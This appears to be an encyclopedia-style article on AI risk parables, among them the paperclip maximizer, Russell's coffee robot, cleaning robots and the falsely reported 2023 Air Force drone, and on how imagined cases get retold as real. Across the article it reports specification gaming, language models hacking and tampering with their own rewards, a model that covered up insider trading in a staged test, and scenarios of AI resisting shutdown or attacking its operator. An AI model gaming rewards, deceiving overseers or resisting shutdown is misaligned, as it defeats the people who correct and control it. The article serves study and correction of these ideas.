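# AI thought experiments mistaken for events that happened

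## Invented, staged and observed cases

People explain the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) with three kinds of stories. Some are invented, such as the one about a machine that is told to produce paperclips and turns the whole world into them, or the one about a robot that is fetching coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. Others come from laboratories, where researchers watched a real program do something they had not wanted. The rest come from ordinary use, where an AI system harmed somebody. Talks, papers and news reports mix all three, and occasionally people repeat an invented case as something that happened. The best documented example is the 2023 story of a US Air Force drone that "killed" its own operator in a test. The Air Force never ran such a test, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023).

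Nearly all these stories describe a failure that can really happen, in which the machine does what its designers asked for but not what they meant.

### How a machine comes to have a goal

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. Its designers write a reward function, a rule that turns whatever the agent just did into points, and the agent shifts toward whatever earned it more points. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases from machine learning, illustrates this with a household robot that has to put away a mug. The robot earns points for getting the mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it.

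Nothing in the points carries the designers' reasons. If they want a tidy house but pay for a lack of visible clutter, the robot could push everything under the tables and collect in full. (Dharna and colleagues offer that robot as an illustration, with a "could" in the sentence. It is not a robot anyone observed.)

The usual name for this is specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The fault in that case was in the reward, but it can also be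 in the simulator, as when a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited the simulator's physics to hook its legs together and slide. Many researchers call both kinds "reward hacking".

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a much-retold case. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a computer game in which the player races a boat around a course. The game awards points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they used the score as the reward.

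The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. Dharna and colleagues partly attribute the behaviour to the map: with the targets in slightly different places, or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles. Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but worried about the same mismatch in settings where it could do harm.

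The boat example is old, but current models still show the same behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading language models in text versions of some small test worlds and scored every run twice, once by the reward the model could see and once by a hidden measure of what the designers cared about. In several worlds, the models did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one, without any training on the task. In the world that tests whether an agent accepts interruption, the models' good hidden scores were misleading, because the models looked safe only as a result of misunderstanding the environment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking during training from specification gaming by a finished model, but allows that training may often cause the gaming.

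### The kinds of cautionary story

A *thought experiment* is a case that someone imagines, without carrying it out or observing it, to test or explain an idea. The Roman poet Lucretius, for example, asked his readers to imagine throwing a spear at the supposed edge of the universe. Either the spear flies on or something beyond the edge stops it, so there is no edge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) calls such cases "devices of the imagination" and describes the usual procedure: picture a situation, let it run, see what happens, and draw a conclusion. Phrases like "let it run" and "see what happens" also describe laboratory experiments, so a listener who misses the opening words has little else to show that the case is imagined. The encyclopedia would not apply the term to every hypothetical, but writers on AI are seldom so strict.

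A *parable* is an old or invented story that people tell for its lesson. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and finds that his food and drink turn too. Krakovna and colleagues open with the Midas story, which they introduce as a myth, then describe agents that researchers really trained, and later a traffic-routing system that they call "hypothetical". They label both invented cases, but each label is a single word, and a reader can easily remember the stories without the labels.

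A *simulation* is a computer run of a modelled situation. In the CoastRunners case, for example, a real learning program steered a modelled boat on a modelled sea, with nobody aboard.

In a *staged test*, testers put a real AI system in a situation they have made up. Dharna and colleagues mention one from 2024 in which testers placed a language model in a simulated company and told it to act as a stock trader. It traded on inside information and then tried to cover this up. The widely reported tests in which chatbots resorted to blackmail were also staged. Dharna and colleagues leave most such tests out of their collection because they wanted behaviour that surprised researchers working on something else. This criterion separates the boat case from the stock trader, because OpenAI's team wanted a benchmark for racing games, whereas the people who invented the trading firm wanted to see whether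 the model would misbehave.

An *incident* is an event outside a test in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses a narrower definition, which requires actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. It classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as "hazards".

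Practice is looser than either definition. The AI Incident Database lists gender bias in Google Translate, which affected real users, alongside the boat in the video game CoastRunners (*Incident 65*). The entry for Incident 65 names OpenAI as both the system's developer and the party it harmed, and the case has no clearer victim. The description mentions a video game, so readers of the entry won't think a real boat burned, but someone who only counts incidents might.

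| Kind | AI system | Setting | Victim | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | Imagined | Imagined | Imagined | Imagined | The paperclip machine |
| Parable | None | Legendary or invented | Legendary or invented | Legendary or invented | King Midas |
| Simulation | A real program, or a model of one | Modelled on a computer | Modelled, if there is one | Modelled | The CoastRunners boat |
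| Staged test | Real | Made up by the testers | Made up by the testers | Normally none outside the story | The stock-trading model |
| Incident | Real | Real | Real | Real, or narrowly avoided | Gender bias in Google Translate |

### Two meanings of "simulation"

Scientists mostly use "simulation" to mean a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrowest sense, as a program that works step by step through the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. A broader definition includes any system that runs on a digital computer and is intended to imitate another system. A boat-racing game fits the broader definition but perhaps not the narrow one. Both definitions require a program to run, which produces output that other people can ask to see.

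Officials often use "simulation" in a broader sense. The World Health Organization's "simulation exercises" include tabletop exercises, in which participants only discuss an emergency, as well as drills and full-scale exercises with real staff and equipment. The US Department of Defense's modelling glossary defines simulation as "a method for implementing a model over time" and gives the war game as an example of a "simulation game". Neither usage requires a computer, so a planner who has only talked through what a rogue drone might do can call that discussion a simulation in keeping with official usage.

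The drone story depended on the word "simulation". According to DefenseScoop, Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a London conference, "We were training it in simulation." Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, guessed that Hamilton meant a BOGGSAT, military slang for a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table". That charitable reading does not make Hamilton's statement accurate, because people talking around a table do not train a drone. Hamilton later clarified that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, "real or simulated", which ruled out a computer simulation as well as a live test.

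The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference and published that clarification, was less clear in its own words. In an email that appears in The Daily Beast's *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone Didn't Try to Kill*, it contrasted the thought experiment with "an actual USAF real-world simulation". That phrase could mean a computer run or an exercise with live aircraft. When a story mentions a "simulation", it is more useful to ask what was run and on what equipment.

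### The error and its degrees

The error is repeating a story as a real event when someone else first presented it as imagined. The person repeating it may be sincere, and usually has no way of knowing how it was first presented.

The seriousness of the mistake depends on how much the retelling adds. Retelling a thought experiment as a simulation adds a program that ran and did something. Retelling a simulation as a physical test adds hardware and a location, so a modelled boat becomes a real one. Retelling a staged test as an incident adds a victim. A story can go through several of these changes, and each new teller may add only a little.

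Staged tests are hard to classify because they are partly real. A real model did produce the threat or the cover-up, and a retelling that reports this much is accurate. The retelling is wrong if it presents the invented company and people as real, or implies that the model behaved this way in the course of ordinary business. There is little evidence for that second claim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews studies of several behaviours including reward hacking, takes it as settled that models can hack their rewards and finds the key uncertainty in whether they would "under naturalistic conditions". In one experiment it reviews, researchers trained models on a series of gameable tasks, and some went on to tamper with their own reward in under one percent of runs in new environments. Further training against the behaviour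 did not eliminate it. The finding is real and worrying, but it came from an artificial curriculum, which press coverage tends to leave out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against their users, notes that claims of scheming in academic papers often reach the popular press "with great fanfare".

The boat example helps distinguish the error defined above from other ways a story can go wrong. If a columnist wrote that the agent had scored ten times as much as human players, that would be exaggeration. If the columnist credited the experiment to a rival laboratory, the story would describe a real event but name the wrong people. If OpenAI had faked the video, the story would be a hoax, because the first teller would have been lying, whereas in the error defined above the first teller was open about having invented the story. Someone who hears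 the paperclip story and concludes that the author expects a world of paperclips has mistaken a scenario for a forecast, but has not claimed that anything took place.

Small errors in the details of a true story are more common than any of these, and even careful people make them. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting blocks along the track, a term for extra points that designers add to make learning easier. In the original account, the points were the game's own score. Dharna and colleagues set out to verify the history of their cases, and 16 of the 26 are new first-hand accounts by the scientists involved, yet they call CoastRunners an Atari game. Clark and Amodei's post doesn't mention Atari. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced the software behind the experiment, lists Atari games separately from Flash games, which ran in a web browser,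 and the racing games it mentions in its early experiments were Flash games. These errors don't change the fact that the event happened, and it is documented with a date and two named authors. A thought experiment retold as fact is different, because correcting the mistake leaves only an argument.

People also make the opposite error and dismiss a real event as hypothetical, which is easy to do after a debunking. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on military AI, told DefenseScoop that he had been sceptical of the drone story from the start, and that there were "lots of instances" of reinforcement learning agents doing surprising things. His favourite was a program that learned to play Tetris badly and then learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose. A reader who concluded from the Air Force's denial that stories of machines gaming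 their goals were all made up would be wrong about the boat, the Lego block and the language models of 2026. Staged tests can be wrongly dismissed in the same way. In the stock-trading test, a real model chose to trade on the tip, even though the firm was invented.

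## Paperclips, coffee and King Midas: the first wordings and the retellings

Most of the stock examples are easy to trace because the people who made them famous published them. Some later retellings change details, misplace quotations or draw a different moral, but very few present the story as something that happened.

### Paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip machine in two sentences of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first is in a list of ways in which a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other technologies. Bostrom warns against expecting it to have human motives. He writes that it "seems perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose only goal is something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and which would resist any attempt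 to change that goal. The second sentence comes near the end, after he says that well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system. He writes that this "could result" in a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips and which starts turning first the earth, then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

Besides those hedges, little in the paper marks the machine as hypothetical. In the introduction, Bostrom writes that the paper can only be a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, but he never calls the machine a thought experiment. Later writers supplied that term, so many retellings label the machine more clearly than the original does.

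A hurried reader could more easily mistake another sentence in the same paper for a report of a test of a real AI. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence on an isolated computer might talk its handlers into releasing it, and says there is "some preliminary experimental evidence" for this. The footnote refers to the "AI Box Experiment" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI risk. No AI took part. Yudkowsky played the AI in a text chat and tried to persuade another person, who played the guard, to let him out. The experiment provides some evidence about what people can be talked into.

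Yudkowsky may have thought of the paperclip example before Bostrom did. He mentioned an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips in a mailing list message in March 2003, about five months before Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Germany. He mentioned it in passing, without explaining the idea or presenting it as new. The dates don't settle who thought of it first, since Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, and Yudkowsky believes he had used the example in an even earlier message. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find that earlier message, but nobody seems to have claimed the money.

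In Bostrom's version of the paperclip story, the programmers give the machine a bad goal. Yudkowsky says he meant a case in which people try to give the machine some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Researchers call the first an outer alignment failure and the second an inner alignment failure. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, records this history and replaces the paperclips with tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody would think to ask a machine to make. According to the entry, paperclips were a suitable example because nobody was likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

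That choice has a drawback. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that the usual reading taught a false lesson, and the people who discussed this in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* were surprised, because they had seen the usual reading nearly everywhere. One asked why he had waited a decade to object. Another worried that people would rightly decide that no one will ever build a paperclip maximizer, then wrongly dismiss the risk it was meant to illustrate. Such a listener knows the story is invented and treats that as a reason to ignore the argument.

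Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made much the same point with a goal that people might really set. He suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself bigger computers.

#### The factory and the interview

Bostrom's 2014 book moved the machine into a factory. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on the book's eighth chapter, quotes the sentence. An AI that manages a factory's production is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and sets about turning the Earth, and then "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe", into paperclips. The sentence drops the earlier "could" and "seems possible". Nobody reading it in the book would mistake it for a real event, because Bostrom uses it there to illustrate infrastructure profusion,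 a type of failure in which a machine fills the world with equipment in the service of some goal. But he told the story in the plain present tense before later writers did.

The most quoted passage is in neither the paper nor the book. It begins "Suppose we have an AI whose only goal" is to make paper clips, and the argument is that the AI would do better without humans, who might switch it off and whose bodies contain atoms it could use. Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, prints the passage directly under a sentence about the 2003 paper, with a footnote to that paper. The paper mentions neither atoms nor an off switch, and it spells "paperclips" as one word, where the passage has two.

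The words are from an interview, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, that the Huffington Post ran in August 2014, about a month after the book came out in Britain. Miles asked Bostrom why a superintelligent AI would seek to improve itself and acquire resources, and the words begin his answer. Miles then suggested the obvious fix of limiting the AI to 100 paper clips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that it would then try to maximize the probability of having made exactly the right number. He said it would still have reason to get people out of the way, and when it had finished it could count the clips again or build a better counting apparatus, perhaps one as big as a planet.

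The borrowed passage opens with "Suppose", so readers can still tell that it is hypothetical despite the wrong footnote. But anyone who trusts the footnote will believe that Bostrom had published the whole argument in 2003, including the machine killing humans so that they can't switch it off and then using them as raw material. The 2003 paper described only a machine that resists changes to its goal and fills space with factories. The point about atoms came from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008, in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, that an AI need neither hate you nor love you, but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

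#### What later writers do with it

Most retellings label the story as hypothetical at the start and then tell it as if it were happening. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* introduces it as Bostrom's favourite "hypothetical". The machine then keeps getting smarter, achieves superintelligence, decides to turn everything on Earth, including the human race, into paper clips, and "goes interstellar". Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) uses both "thought experiment" and "Imagine a machine", then describes a machine that first collects paper clips, then works on its own algorithm, and in the end will buy them, steal them and "perhaps" turn the earth into a factory. (Collecting paper clips rather than making them is a variant of the story, and the Alignment Forum's entry also refers to a "collection".) Neither article would mislead someone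 who read it from the beginning, but a single sentence quoted from the middle might.

Two other writers drop the conditional when they combine the 2003 paper's wording with a different version of the story. Michael Shermer, a science writer, attributes the thought experiment to the 2014 book, tells it in the present tense, and ends with the paper's words about transforming the earth. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about Bostrom and his Oxford institute, starts with a paperclip factory, which isn't in the paper, adds that the system can improve itself, and ends with the same quotation. Both writers leave out "This could result", which is easy to do because the phrase comes more than twenty words before the vivid part. Both do call the story a "thought experiment", so their readers lose little from the omission.

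Academic prose can be more careful. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) introduces the example as something Bostrom "postulated", which makes clear that it is hypothetical.

The loosest wording is in *Can AI Hopes Beat AI Horrors and Live Up To AI Hypes?*, an August 2023 editorial by Shah, a professor of information science. Shah writes that "Bostrom shows through his thought experiment that pretty soon this AI learns" to make paper clips from other materials, starting with chairs and walls. The passage includes the words "thought experiment", but an imagined case can't *show* that an AI learns something the way a laboratory run can. A picture below the passage is captioned as a "computer prediction" of an AI destroying everything to make paperclips. Presumably an image generator drew it from that description, but a reader who only glances at the picture and caption could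 conclude that a computer had forecast the outcome. Shah corrects that impression after the picture by calling the story far-fetched.

None of these writers claims that anyone built the machine, but a handful of published texts can't show how often people have misunderstood the story. Such mistakes are probably more common in conversation, which leaves few records, than in print. Still, there is good reason to expect few people to make this mistake about paperclips, because anyone can see that an AI hasn't turned the world into them. A smaller story, in which a factory's software ruined one company by ordering too much wire, would be far easier to believe and slower to check.

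Some real events are also associated with the paperclip story. In October 2017 the designer Frank Lantz released a game in which the player is the AI and turns all matter into paperclips, so a program now runs the scenario, though a human makes the decisions. In 2023 a prankster sent thousands of paperclips to OpenAI's offices to warn of an AI apocalypse.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the coffee story mostly in talks, which makes its first telling hard to date. It was in print by March 2017, when Vanity Fair quoted him as saying that a sufficiently advanced machine will protect itself even if nobody programs it to. His example was a machine told to fetch the coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". In a TED talk that spring, he told the audience that if they remembered one thing, it should be nearly the same line. His 2019 book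 *Human Compatible* argues that a machine with the objective of fetching coffee will, if it is intelligent enough, understand that it will fail if someone switches it off first, and so it will acquire a second objective of disabling the switch.

Fetching a cup of coffee is an ordinary task with a clear end, but it still gives Russell's robot a reason to resist being switched off. That reason comes entirely from the errand, since the robot has no survival instinct and no grudge against anyone. The example therefore answers two objections people often raise to the paperclip machine, that nobody would give a machine such a silly, endless goal and that someone could always turn it off. Russell also uses the example to introduce a remedy, which he and his colleagues worked out mathematically. A machine that is unsure what the human wants can have a reason to let itself be switched off.

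A single word marks the coffee case as invented, "if" in the magazine and "suppose" in the book. People who shorten the story usually keep the slogan, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, which is safe because it doesn't describe an event. A longer summary, such as "A robot that was fetching coffee resisted being switched off", is riskier because it could be the first line of a news item. Robots do carry drinks and have off switches, and a listener couldn't tell that the story was false by looking around. This story would be more likely than the paperclips to circulate as fact.

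It is hard to say whether that has happened. No retelling on record has a named speaker, a date and a correction, as the Air Force drone story does, but nobody appears to have looked systematically. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most retellings are in lectures and podcasts.

Some writers put a similar case as a question, which is difficult to repeat as a report of a real event. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) reprints a passage in which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich supposes that a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and asks whether it would drive at 125 miles an hour and put pedestrians at risk. A careless reteller could still answer the question and report the answer as something that happened.

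### The cleaning robot and the vacuum cleaner

One of the best-known household robots is a fictional vacuum cleaner in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. It operates in a world of two squares, each either clean or dirty. The authors say this world is made up, which lets them invent variations. In one, the designer measures the machine's performance by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A rational agent could then do very well by sucking up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and sucking it up again.

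They use this example in the chapter that explains how to choose a measure of success, and they immediately give the remedy, which is to reward the machine for a clean floor rather than for the amount of dirt it picks up. The vacuum cleaner illustrates that rule, and they don't suggest that any manufacturer made the mistake.

The vacuum cleaner story is easy to believe, and people own robot vacuum cleaners. It also has the same structure as the real cases in the literature on specification gaming. An agent that circles a lagoon to hit the same reappearing targets behaves much like a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again. OpenAI trained the first and two textbook authors imagined the second, but the two look alike in a list of bullet points, so a teacher could plausibly but wrongly present both as things that reinforcement learning agents "do".

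*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, uses another cleaning robot to explain five kinds of accident. The paper explicitly introduces it as a "fictional robot" that cleans up messes in an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it might close its eyes. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Like the vacuum cleaner, it might make new messes so that it can clean them up.

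"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses one familiar machine to connect problems that researchers had studied separately, and the example worked well enough that "the cleaning robot" became a common shorthand. That shorthand gives the least indication that the robot is invented. The paper calls the robot "fictional" only once, at the beginning, so a reader who goes straight to the section on reward hacking will miss the word. After that, the paper marks the robot as hypothetical mainly by using "might" for nearly everything it does.

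Shah's editorial also describes a cleaning AI, and here the wording does shift, from scenario to simulation. After the paperclips, Shah introduces a "scenario" called the Sorcerer's Apprentice. An AI watches a person tidying a room and learns to pick things up and close the drawers. It works out that a room has the most usable space when it is empty, so it throws everything away. A few lines later, Shah writes, "And that's what it ends up doing in this simulation".

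Shah names no researchers, program or date for it. Somebody may have run such a simulation and the editorial omits the reference. More likely, Shah used "simulation" loosely and never meant to claim that software had emptied a virtual room, but a reader can't tell. If the cleaner was only imagined, readers who take the word in its scientific sense will mistake it for a computer run, though there is no sign that Shah intended to deceive them. Shah then describes the Air Force drone as a "recent simulation study" that "showed" the same kind of thing, although Colonel Hamilton had already said that the Air Force never ran one. Because Shah has already called the invented cleaner a simulation, the drone seems like a second example.

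(The name is borrowed too. In the old tale the apprentice enchants an object to fetch water and can't make it stop, so the house floods. Summers Stay dates the story to the second century and notes that most people know it from Disney.)

Among the stock examples, this is the clearest documented slide towards fact, and it is a single word in a single editorial.

### King Midas

No one in AI offers King Midas as evidence that anything happened. He was probably a real king who ruled Phrygia, in what is now Turkey, in the eighth century BC. The golden touch is legend, and writers on AI say so or take it for granted, but they confuse who told which version of the story.

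Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem from the early first century, has the fullest ancient account. The god Bacchus offers Midas a wish as thanks for the return of his old companion Silenus, and Midas asks for the golden touch. He is delighted when he turns a twig, a stone and an apple to gold. Then his bread hardens and his wine turns to liquid gold, and he begs to lose the gift. Bacchus sends him to wash at the source of the river Pactolus, and he survives. No daughter appears in the poem. More than three centuries earlier, Aristotle had mentioned Midas as an example of a man who could die of hunger surrounded by wealth, so the ancient versions already differed on how serious the consequences were.

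Russell has done the most to make Midas a standard figure in AI safety, and he uses "the King Midas problem" to mean giving a machine a purpose that isn't quite what we want. In his version, Midas's food, drink and relatives all turn to gold, and he dies in misery and starvation. The starvation is closer to Aristotle's version than to Ovid's, and neither includes the relatives.

Russell likes to pair the Midas story with a warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener wrote in 1960 that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. His essay used other fables, namely the sorcerer's apprentice, the fisherman and the genie, and "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Russell seems to have added the Midas comparison, and anyone who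 credits it to Wiener has probably merged Russell's story with Wiener's warning.

Midas's daughter was added to the legend much later. She appears in "The Golden Touch", a story in *A Wonder-Book for Girls and Boys*, Nathaniel Hawthorne's 1851 retelling of Greek myths for children. Midas kisses her and she turns into a golden statue. An earlier version with a daughter may exist, but Hawthorne's storyteller treats her as his own invention. He says that nobody but himself has ever heard of her, and that he chose to call her Marygold because he likes odd names.

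Midas's daughter makes the story much better for teaching about AI. She is an innocent person harmed by somebody else's badly stated wish, which is what people fear from a powerful machine, whereas a king who goes hungry through his own foolishness gets what he deserves. It is unsurprising, then, that she has become part of the legend. Summers Stay, discussing stories about wishes that go wrong, writes that "the ancient Greeks also told stories of King Midas turning his daughter to gold". She actually comes from Hawthorne's American children's book, written two thousand years or more later. Hawthorne told his readers explicitly that she was made up, but an academic author still took her for ancient tradition. The error doesn't weaken the chapter's argument, because a parable about careless wishes works equally well from either century.

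## The Air Force drone that never killed its operator

The drone story is much easier to trace than the coffee robot story because nearly every step has a name and a date. It began at a conference in London, and a public correction followed about ten days later.

### The talk and the summary

On 23 and 24 May 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society held a summit in London on the future of air combat. One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He also commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing drones that fly themselves. He would have been one of the people most likely to know if a drone had turned on its operator in an Air Force simulation.

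On 26 May, Robinson and Bridgewater, two editors at the society, published a long summary of the event, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. Hamilton appears near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" (Skynet is the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films.) The editors wrote that "one simulated test" had ended with a drone attacking its operator, and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation" and, a little later, "It killed the operator." The quotation does not include a word like "imagine" or "suppose", though he may have used one at the summit.

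The rest of the summary made it natural to picture a computer simulation. Robinson and Bridgewater also describe the Royal Air Force's networked flight simulators, and a Pentagon research project in which an AI plays a commercial wargame thousands or even millions of times. Directly after Hamilton's story, they describe another US Air Force officer who writes short stories about future operations to make decision-makers think, and they call those stories fiction. They say Hamilton's example seems "plucked from a science fiction thriller", but they present it as a test.

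### How the story works

The drone's job is to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and it earns points for destroying them. A human operator makes the final decision on each strike and sometimes says no. The drone earns no points when the operator refuses a strike, so it kills the operator. The trainers respond by deducting points for killing the operator. The drone then destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders instead.

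The operator has the same role as the off switch in Russell's coffee example. The second half of the story adds the lesson that patching a bad goal by penalizing one route to the points leaves the other routes open.

In Robinson and Bridgewater's account, the human gives the final "go/no go", which leaves the drone's motive unexplained. If the drone can't fire without a "go", killing the operator or cutting the link stops it from earning any more points. It gains only if silence counts as permission or if it can change its own rules. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, which first reported the test as real, asked whether the software could rewrite its own parameters, and why the designers had only deducted points for attacks on friendly forces when they could have blocked them.

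For the drone to learn these attacks by trial and error, somebody would also have had to put an operator and a tower into the simulation as things it could blow up, and the drone would have had to hit them often enough for the effect on its score to register. That is possible, but it would take much more deliberate setup than the story suggests. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* mentions similar suggestions on social media that any such experiment was more likely a planned scenario than a drone learning as it went.

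### Screenshots and headlines

Few people noticed the summary for its first five days. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI*, social media accounts began posting screenshots of Hamilton's paragraphs on 31 May, and many of the posts omitted or missed that the story took place in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reproduces one tweet that people shared hundreds of times. In its five short sentences, the Air Force trains a drone, the drone attacks "the human operators", the Air Force trains it not to, and it attacks "comm towers" instead. The tweet doesn't use the word "simulation", and it turns Hamilton's single operator and single tower into several of each.

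News outlets reported the story on 1 June. Vice's headline survives in Slashdot's copy, *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test*. Channel 4's fact-checkers quoted the same headline a day later with quotation marks around "Kills", so either Vice added them or Slashdot dropped them. The Guardian (2023) put "kill" in quotation marks from the start, but described "a virtual test staged by the US military". Vice and the Guardian both made clear that nobody had really died and attributed the account to Hamilton, but they wrongly treated the test itself as established when he was the only source for it.

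Other articles were less precise. TweakTown's headline, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, presents the death as real, although the article mentions a "military simulation". Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* turned the one simulation into several, and later added that the simulation had never happened.

Retellings also changed the tower, which Hamilton had described as a communication tower. Fox News called it a "control tower" in its headline, and Channel 4 repeated the phrase in its fact-check. By 4 June the writer Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, had put the operator in "a specific air-traffic control tower". Channel 4 and Doctorow were both debunking the story.

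The timing helped the story spread. Technology leaders had been publicly warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and earlier that week Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, had told the BBC that the military should not have AI powers at all. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who was sceptical from the beginning, told DefenseScoop that a year earlier the story might have interested only "a few niche communities" that follow military AI.

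Some readers guessed the truth before any official confirmed it. People on Twitter soon questioned the story, and some suggested the military was using "simulation" to mean a hypothetical scenario, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by Low (2023).

### "Misspoke" or "taken out of context"

Insider, which had run its own version of the story, asked the Air Force about it. Ann Stefanek, a spokesperson at Air Force headquarters, replied that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She added that it appeared the colonel's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

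On 2 June the society added a correction to its summary, saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the rogue drone was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton told the society, adding that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to realise that this was "a plausible outcome".

These explanations differ on whether the fault lies with Hamilton, for misspeaking, or with whoever quoted him out of context. Robinson and Bridgewater quoted him at some length, and "We trained the system" becomes hypothetical only if he had told the audience beforehand that he was making it up, which he doesn't claim in his correction. "Misspoke" therefore fits the record better, though it is a mild word for a story with two rounds of training and an unexpected turn. "Anecdotal" doesn't help, since an anecdote is normally about something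 that happened.

The Air Force never quite chose between the two explanations. In her statement to Full Fact and Air Force Times, Stefanek added that this was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", but kept the complaint about context. When DefenseScoop later asked for more information or an interview with Hamilton, a spokesperson replied that the service had clarified his statement "immediately after inaccurate reporting occurred". Some of the reporting was inaccurate, but the main error was already in the society's summary, and Robinson and Bridgewater got it from Hamilton.

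Nobody has said publicly who devised the scenario. Full Fact could find no further details about the thought experiment or where outside the military it came from, and The War Zone was still asking about its context when it last updated its article. *US military denies AI-controlled drone killed its operator*, from the digest Improve the News, gives the source as Bostrom's paperclip machine, but neither Hamilton nor Stefanek mentioned Bostrom in their statements. The scenario does resemble Bostrom's, but that doesn't show where Hamilton got it. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, made the origin a little less clear by telling DefenseScoop that the thought experiment was "an example of DOD taking safety seriously", which seems to credit the department with a scenario that someone else may have devised.

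If the scenario did come from outside, Hamilton was retelling it, and it may have stopped being described as a thought experiment before any journalist saw it. The correction is compatible with two explanations. He may have known that the scenario was imaginary and slipped into "we" to make it vivid, as speakers do. Or he may have half-remembered it as a result that someone had obtained, although that makes it harder to see why he said "we".

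### The fact-checks and the doubters

In *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2023) examined an Instagram video dated 2 June. In the video, Philip DeFranco, a YouTuber who comments on current events, said the Air Force was working with a drone that would "kill its operators" in simulations. Tuquero rated the claim false after tracing it to the society's summary and the correction.

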